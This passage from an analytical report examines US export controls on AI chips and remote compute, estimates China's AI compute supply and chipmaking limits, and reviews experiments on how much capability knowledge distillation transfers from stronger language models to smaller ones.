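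The rule leaves some gaps. According to the National Law Review, it does not cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. BIS may grant licences case by case, and it is too early to tell how strict it will be.

### Was renting already illegal?

BIS says some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. That year's rules required a licence to send chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this as covering any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, even remotely. It has advised companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, and presents the new rule as "a logical extension of existing controls" (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

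The earlier conduct of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggests that existing export rules do not give it power over remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider sends nothing to the user. When BIS issued its 2023 rules, it was still asking the public how it should treat rented computing (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors*, 2023). In May 2025 it described training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, not as a violation in itself (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). BIS also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which it would not have needed if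 it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

BIS began to change its position in 2026. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reports that in May the bureau reminded exporters that the headquarters rule still applied, but let data centres that had received chips without a proper licence keep using them for now.

WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule. The control over computing as a service is probably the legally weakest part. BIS has licensed chip shipments for years, so a successful lawsuit might let existing data centres keep their Chinese customers without making it easy to build new data centres for those customers.

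### Where Chinese compute comes from

ChinaTalk converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. This ignores differences in memory and software but puts all the sources on one scale.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
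| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk author estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got almost the same figure. But ChinaTalk says it is confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude.

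Rental is the largest and least certain source. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025. This is an upper bound on Chinese use, which must be far lower because other customers rent chips too.

Chinese companies can probably use distant chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communication. The chips in a cluster need fast connections to one another, but the laboratory that rents the cluster can be anywhere. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, according to the non-profit 80,000 Hours. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to take the finished model home.

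Estimates of smuggling are also uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100-equivalents, then 312,000 after news of an alleged scheme to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI added up specific allegations and got almost 300,000 by the end of 2025. It warns that the true total could be lower, because courts have not tested most of the allegations, or higher, because some smuggling goes undetected.

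Enforcement can reduce China's supply. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits to export AI chips. But it also reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are made for gaming and design and fall just below the legal limits, and ChinaTalk's table does not include them.

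Many of the chips counted as Chinese are also partly foreign. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million processor dies (single pieces of silicon) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one processor die and the 910C uses two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would need 1.9 million dies. The TSMC dies alone could have been enough for all of these chips, although Huawei also had dies from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

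### Three widely quoted figures

80,000 Hours, which argues that fear of China is a poor reason not to slow AI down, puts American computing power at 16 times China's and American production at 50 times China's. It expects two-thirds of Chinese compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027.

The 16-fold figure looks too high for the start of 2026. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the whole world. If China had access to 2.8 million of them, the rest of the world had about 6 times as much. Counting only the chips inside China raises the ratio to 10. American companies also do not own all the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that the five largest American cloud owners hold just over 70 percent of the world total. Earlier estimates were similar. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate of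 a fivefold gap and RAND's estimate of up to tenfold.

But the gap grew in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents that year and Huawei 880,000. Adding these to the earlier stocks makes the gap about 15-fold for chips inside China, or 11-fold if Chinese companies still rent as much as before. The 16-fold figure is reasonable for late 2026 if rented chips are excluded. They should be included, because a laboratory can train on them, but the new rule could make the higher figure the right one. Using 16-fold instead of 11-fold adds less than two months to the expected lag under the previous section's formula.

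The figure of 50 for production is at the top of the published range. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that warns against selling advanced chips to China, estimated that America would produce 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. The estimate is 49 if Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at their speed in 4-bit arithmetic, and 21 if they are counted at their 8-bit speed. A separate analysis by the institute put the ratio at 31. Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia and Huawei imply a ratio of 26, which would be higher if Google's own chips were included and lower if China's smaller chipmakers were. A ratio of 25 to 30 is easier to defend than 50. These comparisons count chips as American if American companies design them, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

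The two-thirds figure matches ChinaTalk's count for early 2026, in which American chips made up 68 percent. For that share to hold at the end of 2027, China must keep getting two new H100-equivalents from American chips for every one from its own. That was plausible while rental was growing, but 80,000 Hours made its projection before the remote-access rule came out. If all rental ended and China added only Huawei's 2026 output, American chips would make up about a third of its compute.

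This is consistent with TrendForce's estimate that domestic suppliers will have nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The estimate covers only the Chinese market in that year, so it excludes chips abroad and chips China already had.

### Lithography

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and American and Dutch restrictions have kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC therefore uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength and builds up each fine pattern in several steps, which takes more time and leaves more room for errors.

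SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to replace ASML's until after 2030. Until then, SMIC probably cannot advance beyond a process comparable to TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, which is several years old.

Defects add to the problem. If they occur at random, with an average of d per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that have none is

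yield = e^(−dA)

SMIC's yield on its 7-nanometre process was reportedly below 50 percent in 2025, against 90 percent at TSMC, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Smaller dies have better yields. If half of all 665-square-millimetre dies work, the Poisson yield formula gives 66 percent for 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei cut the size of its processor dies by about this much between the 910C and the new Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. The smaller dies leave each chip with less silicon to compute with.

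Even so, the supply of processor dies does not currently limit Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tighter limit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor and linked to it by thousands of short connections. Without it, the processor is idle much of the time because the data it needs hasn't arrived. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

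Huawei has been getting by on a mixture of sources. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production as follows.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 AI chips have Chinese-made memory, if those with CXMT's slower memory are included. The 80,000 Hours figure of about 16 percent is right for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone. Huawei has already found a way around part of the memory shortage, but the resulting chip, the 950PR, is good for only some kinds of work. It suits the stage in which a model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

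The stockpile will run out in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. From then on, Huawei will depend more on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives the difference in total output:

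11 × 9 ≈ 100

With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise that to only 11 percent.

### Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's

Huawei's strongest AI chip is the Ascend 950DT, which it planned for the last quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware compares the chip's specifications with those of Nvidia's Rubin, and Epoch AI provides the transistor density figures.

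| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second (thousand trillion) | 2 | 35 | 17.5-fold |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 2-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 19 to 22 | About 5-fold |
| Transistors per square millimetre (million) | 113 | 224 | 2-fold |

The 950DT also has only about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

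Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300, from the Nvidia generation before Rubin, about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's CloudMatrix also connects 384 chips into a single system, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. China can therefore make up for weak chips by using more of them, if it can produce enough.

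Software makes the gap between Chinese and Western chips larger in practice than their specifications suggest. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's programming system, CANN, unstable and poorly documented. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. According to Semafor, DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips (*DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure*, 2025). But some Chinese developers are now switching to domestic systems. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it described as the first in China trained entirely on domestic chips (The Edge Singapore), and DeepSeek is moving its software to CANN.

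### Chinese output to 2030

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will add only about 20 percent to transistor density, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each chip. Nvidia is enlarging its chips as well, and in 2028 it expects to ship Feynman, which stacks layers of processor circuits. Huawei plans to do the same with a technique called LogicFolding, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030. Epoch AI concludes that even if Huawei's entire plan works, its chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

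The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reaches a similar result from different assumptions. It supposes that Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, figures it describes as very aggressive. The total computing power of Huawei's output would still fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

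Tao cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that China's compute will rise 2.7-fold between 2025 and 2028. That is about 39 percent a year, far below the four- to fivefold yearly growth in the compute used to train notable models.

These projections stop at 2030 or earlier. Growth could be faster in 2031 if LogicFolding works or Chinese lithography improves. But a factory needs time to install new machines and reach good yields, and building the chips into a cluster and training a model on it takes more time. So a Chinese model that takes the lead by the end of 2031 will probably have been developed mostly on chips made by 2030.

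### Do the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Chinese laboratories have reported shortages of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek admitted it could not offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips. Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026 when a surge of users exceeded its computing capacity. Both shortages were in compute for running models rather than training them, but the more of its scarce chips a company uses to serve customers, the fewer it has left for research.

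The strongest evidence on training comes from a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents compute to train its models and prefers overseas providers. If it lost all overseas access, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. The source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. At the recent American rate of progress, a six-month delay would set Moonshot back about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

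Zhipu's delay, which Tom's Hardware blames on reduced access to chips, is weaker evidence of the export controls' effect than it first appears. Reuters reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but did not, partly because of American companies' defences against distillation. The remote-access rule took effect only on 19 November and gave data centres 90 days to get licences, so it can hardly have caused the delay up to then. But a source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

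The sources are anonymous, and both companies have reasons to stress a shortage, for instance if they want Beijing to let them import H200s. But Moonshot's actions fit the account. It scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information, and stepped up its search for capacity in Europe. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

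### The argument that controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls have pushed Chinese laboratories to become more efficient and created a protected market for Chinese chips. The most prominent of them, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, called China "nanoseconds behind" the United States and wants to sell it more Nvidia chips so that its developers keep using American technology.

Bernstein analysts estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market could drop from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That gives Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a reason to exaggerate how close China is, but it also shows that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. TrendForce expected them to supply about half of China's high-end market in 2026 and later raised its estimate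 to nearly 90 percent.

Chinese policy has also shaped the country's supply of compute. The government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the main controls, and has spent heavily on it since. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Without American controls, China would probably still have built up its own chip industry, but more slowly and with more Nvidia chips in its data centres in the meantime.

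The critics have a point about efficiency, because Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after October 2022. Jin and colleagues found that shift and also compared how often developers copied public code for language models before and after major American policy changes. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference of 0.131 excludes any trend that affected both countries equally.

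It does not remove the effects of changes that affected only China, such as Beijing's support for open-source software or the success of Qwen and DeepSeek. Copying code is also very different from building a leading model. ChatGPT, which came out less than eight weeks after the first controls, is an obvious alternative explanation for the shift in research.

It is also hard to choose a start date for before-and-after comparisons. DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek then trained V3 on H800s, which the first rules still allowed. Its success in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory can do under controls that actually deny it chips. The delays of late 2026 are hard to attribute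 to chip rules alone, because defences against distillation tightened at about the same time.

Nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited American chips. The controls backfired only if scarcity improved the laboratories' methods enough to outweigh the missing compute, which is unlikely with a deficit of around tenfold.

### Two years and five years

The controls will probably have their greatest effect in 2027 and 2028. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out just as the new rule threatens access to rented compute, and Chinese HBM production will still be small. Laboratories that rent most of their compute, such as Moonshot, are more exposed than those that own chips. The size of the effect depends on enforcement. If BIS grants few licences, Chinese laboratories will also lose access to rented compute in Europe, and smuggling will become more profitable.

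The controls' net effect by 2031 is less clear. Chinese chipmakers will have had five more years of nearly guaranteed customers, and Chinese developers will have worked out many of the faults in Huawei's software. The controls helped bring about both benefits. But lithography and memory hold Huawei back more than a lack of customers does, and projections to 2030 still put China's output well below America's. By 2031, the controls will most likely have left China with a large compute deficit and a stronger domestic industry that could matter more in later years.

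A change in American policy could close the gap in compute faster than Chinese factories can. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would have cut the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 from at least 21-fold to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold. In 2025 the US government banned H20 sales to China and allowed them again within three months. Americans will elect a new president in 2028, and the present controls will last until the end of 2031 only if the next administration keeps them.

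## Experiments on what distillation transfers

A laboratory that cannot get enough chips can buy answers from a model that someone else trained with more. Published experiments show that a small model can acquire much of a stronger model's ability in mathematics and programming by training on its written solutions. This takes far less compute than learning the same behaviour by trial and error. Models trained only by imitation usually remain weaker than their teachers, but after further training with reinforcement learning, the American model Olmo 3 outscored one of its teachers on some tests.

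### Learning from probabilities and from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. A network that sorts pictures gives each possible label i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Suppose a picture of a BMW gets a score of 10 for "BMW", 5 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". The probabilities are then 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 percent. Unlike the correct label, the small probabilities show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. At a temperature of 5, the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the two smaller ones are large enough for a student to learn from.

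Hinton and his co-authors tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network trained alone had none of the usual safeguards against memorising its examples. More surprisingly, the smaller network could learn to recognise 3s without any in its training examples. After the researchers corrected its bias against that label, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

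A language model makes a similar choice at every token, with its whole vocabulary as the possible labels. Outsiders cannot copy a closed model in this way. As Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the programming interfaces of such models do not provide the probabilities that the method needs. Outsiders get text, and they train their own model to predict it. Let P(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) the student's, and y the token that the teacher actually wrote. The error that training tries to reduce at each position is

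−Σᵥ P(v) ln p(v) with full probabilities

−ln p(y) with text alone

If the teacher continued the same text many times, the average of the second quantity would approach the first. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text in principle, but it needs more text to do so.

### Why written reasoning is worth more than answers

The answer to a problem in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999. That is about 10 bits of information, and it doesn't show how to solve the next problem. A reasoning model's working is much longer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition questions. A student model trained on this text gets a training signal from every token, including those where the teacher checks a step or abandons a bad approach.

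Reinforcement learning (RL) takes a long time to find such habits, whereas a student model's first training example can already contain one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone, without worked examples. The word "wait", which often marks a second look at an earlier step, hardly appeared in its reasoning at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 training steps. The full run took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts in total.

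RL took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s for R1-Zero and another 41,000 for R1, while creating the data for fine-tuning took 5,000. Anyone who trains on a finished model's output avoids most of the RL computation.

RL also works only on models that sometimes succeed at the task, and small models may not. In DeepSeek's early trials, RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and it began to work well only at 32 billion. RL can still work on a small model, though. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3 percent on the AIME after RL, compared with 7.9 percent for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

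American companies have reacted by hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models do not show it by default, and according to Interconnects, Google quickly stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. The text that remains visible is still somewhat useful for distillation. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) compared several shortened training texts and found that the text a teacher model writes after it finishes reasoning gave the best balance of accuracy and length, and worked better than summaries of the same length. The comparison ranked only shortened texts, so hiding the full reasoning may still make distillation less effective.

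### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek generated about 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models, without any RL afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3, R1's base model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, 3,700 times as many. However, the Qwen and Llama models had already gone through their own long pretraining, which distillation did not replace.

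The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
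| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, RL without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models are the most informative pair, because they started from the same pretrained weights. DeepSeek trained one on examples from R1 and the other by RL for over 10,000 steps. The distilled model scored 26 points higher on the AIME, 17 higher on programming and 7 higher on science. The RL model was a reasonable baseline for the time, since it performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size. But this was one training run, and a better RL recipe might have reduced the difference. The comparison also leaves out the cost of developing R1,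 which had to exist before it could be distilled. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is economical, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL.

These results changed the view, suggested by experiments in 2023, that a student picks up its teacher's style more than its ability. Style cannot explain a score of 72.6 on the AIME, which gives credit only for correct numerical answers. The later students learned from long reasoning instead of finished replies, and they started from better base models.

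Style and ability are also harder to separate in reasoning models, because the way a model writes is partly the way it works through a problem. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that distilled models use logical connectives and human-sounding expressions much more often than the base model or models trained by RL alone. They also more often try several approaches and comment on the state of their own reasoning. The paper attributes their success to this flexibility, which is plausible, but counting words and behaviours does not by itself prove that they cause the better scores.

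The study appeared in the July 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Hindustan Times cites another result from the same collection, in which a small DeepSeek student's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. DeepSeek published neither score for its students, so the test or its settings probably differed.

### Limits by size and by subject

Smaller students keep less of the teacher's ability, and some abilities decline much sooner than others as size falls. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 36 percent on the harder AIME and 26 percent on programming. It answered 33.8 percent of the science questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

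A student's performance depends on more than its size. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored slightly higher than the 32-billion Qwen student on science (65.2 percent) and slightly lower on the AIME (70.0 percent). The Llama model seems to have started with more knowledge, and the Qwen model with better preparation in mathematics.

The smallest student models may learn better from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that these students learn better from shorter and simpler reasoning. Mixing long and short examples, or examples from large and small teachers, worked better than using either kind alone.

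The gains are largest in mathematics. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested models on 27 kinds of task and found that distillation helped most with complex calculation, where the average improvement was 63 percent. Epoch AI estimates that matching the students' scores in the Qwen experiment by pretraining alone would have taken several times as much compute for GPQA and several orders of magnitude more for MATH. An estimate of the compute saved by distillation therefore means little without the test it is based on.

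Knowledge transfers poorly because a small model can store fewer facts, and reasoning examples mention few of them. OpenAI's commercial "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, are an example. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it on every task.

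Distillers can make up for having less data by using it more carefully. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 131,000 reasoning examples, including the incorrect ones that developers usually throw away, so that it also learned what to avoid. The model scored 83.1 percent on MATH-500, almost the same as DeepSeek's distilled model of that size, which was trained on six times as many examples. Limits on how much text a distiller can collect will therefore matter less as methods improve, at least for mathematics.

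### How much pretraining can a teacher save?

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published its data and every stage of training. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model learned from about 2.25 million examples, mostly written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The institute trained it on a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B, which is the same size.

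Epoch AI takes sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved in that project. That limit is generous because, besides distillation, Olmo 3 benefited from better selection of pretraining data and from its own RL, and because it did not fully match the model in the comparison. Epoch AI writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only that it narrowed the gap to Qwen 3.

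The sixfold figure also leaves out the teachers' compute. Training the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.4 million chip-hours. Lambert reports that the project used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with cloud credits, to produce synthetic data. Hours on different chips are hard to compare, but producing the data may have taken as much computing as training the model. A Chinese company that buys answers from an American one does not need chips for this work. For a laboratory under export controls, that may matter more than any reduction in total compute.

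When the institute trained Olmo 3 on further reasoning from Qwen 3 32B, the model got worse. But when it paired each of the same answers with a poor one from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better answer, this raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 66.2 to 70.7 percent. Lambert adds that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly harm a student, and thinks Chinese laboratories have probably become good at avoiding this.

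### From small students to frontier models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as DeepSeek's largest Qwen student. It can hold far more of a teacher's knowledge, so the losses in small students probably exaggerate what a Chinese flagship would lose. In other respects the experiments make distillation look too powerful. The Qwen models that DeepSeek started from had not yet been trained to reason at length, so good examples could improve them quickly. A laboratory that already has a strong reasoning model is closer to the position of Olmo 3 when more copying began to make it worse. R1's students were also trained on their teacher's full reasoning, whereas customers do not see the full reasoning of the leading American models.

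The tests are a further problem. DeepSeek gave its students single questions with answers that a program could check, while frontier models increasingly work as agents over hundreds of steps. Suppose a student departs from what its teacher would have done in 1 percent of steps. The chance that it follows the teacher throughout a task of 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

and for 400 steps it is 2 percent. Many departures do no harm, and a good agent recovers from the others. But a record of the teacher's successful work rarely shows how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes. Epoch AI, following Lambert, therefore expects Chinese laboratories to need large-scale RL of their own in which models learn from their own attempts.

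Distillation may also help more with long tasks, because another model's successful attempts save more time and money when attempts are slow and expensive to score. DeepSeek used little RL on software engineering for R1 because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 41 points on the AIME but by only 7 on a set of real programming problems. Lambert also considered Claude Opus 4.6 an especially valuable teacher of agentic work, because no other model handled it as well. This was one practitioner's judgement at the time, and he expected the advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

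### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Hindustan Times compares a laboratory that distils to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ByteDance's ban on distillation reportedly rested on much the same view. The mathematics supports this view for imitation alone, because the error in the formula for full probabilities is smallest when p equals P, so a perfect student would be a copy of its teacher.

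A student can do somewhat better than that if somebody selects what it copies. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems in a single attempt. When it answered each problem 64 times, its most common answer was right for 86.7 percent of the problems, and at least one answer was right for 90 percent. A student that trained only on correct solutions could therefore, in principle, become more reliable than R1, although none of DeepSeek's students did on the four tests in the table. Selection requires a way to tell which answers are correct, so it works best in mathematics and programming. It adds little on problems that the teacher never solves.

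Distilling from several teachers can work better than distilling from one. Hinton and his colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values. One network classified 58.9 percent of short sound segments correctly, and the ten networks' averaged predictions were correct for 61.1 percent. A single student trained to imitate the group reached 60.8 percent, which is better than an individual network but worse than the group. American models differ from one another much more than those ten did. A Chinese laboratory could train a model to imitate Claude in programming and GPT in mathematics, and the result could be better overall than either. In each subject, though, the model would still tend to be no better than its best teacher.

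The evidence is stronger for student models that are later trained with RL. Olmo 3 is again the clearest case, because Qwen 3 32B supplied the preferred answers for the stage just before RL. The scores after RL are from Olmo 3.1, the extended version.

| Test | Olmo 3 before RL | Olmo 3.1 after RL | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 70.7 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| OMEGA, mathematics | 45.2 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
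| IFBench, following precise instructions | 34.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 74.5 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 81.9 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA, science | 57.6 | 56.7 | 67.3 |

On the first three tests, RL took the student from just below its teacher to clearly above it. Ettinger and colleagues had included mathematics and following precise instructions in the RL tasks, so these gains were in skills they had trained. The tasks also included programming, but there the student stayed behind its teacher, and in science it got no closer. This is good evidence that a student can surpass its teacher in particular skills, but weak evidence that it can do so on a broad measure. Qwen 3 32B was also a mid-sized model that anyone could download, and its developer had far stronger models.

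In an example Lambert gives from nearer the frontier, Anthropic's mid-sized model, probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at one point better than its larger Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company, and argues that distillation therefore does not rule out a Chinese lead, though he thinks one is unlikely. However, he is inferring the cause from outside Anthropic, and the company could use its own model's probabilities and unreleased versions, which a foreign rival cannot.

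To overtake American models in this way, a Chinese laboratory would need a great deal of compute after distillation. Most of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts, which, as Lambert points out, have to come from the model being trained. A teacher model can help the laboratory reach a good starting point sooner, but after that the chip shortage matters again. A lead gained this way would also not come from the laboratory's own research alone.

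A model may not need a teacher to learn to reason. R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples of reasoning, reached 77.9 percent on the AIME, only two points below the finished R1. It was much worse at general conversation, and it mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers do not account for the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which Alibaba released a month before OpenAI's o1, when there was no reasoning model to copy.

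## Reported distillation campaigns, and the gap without them

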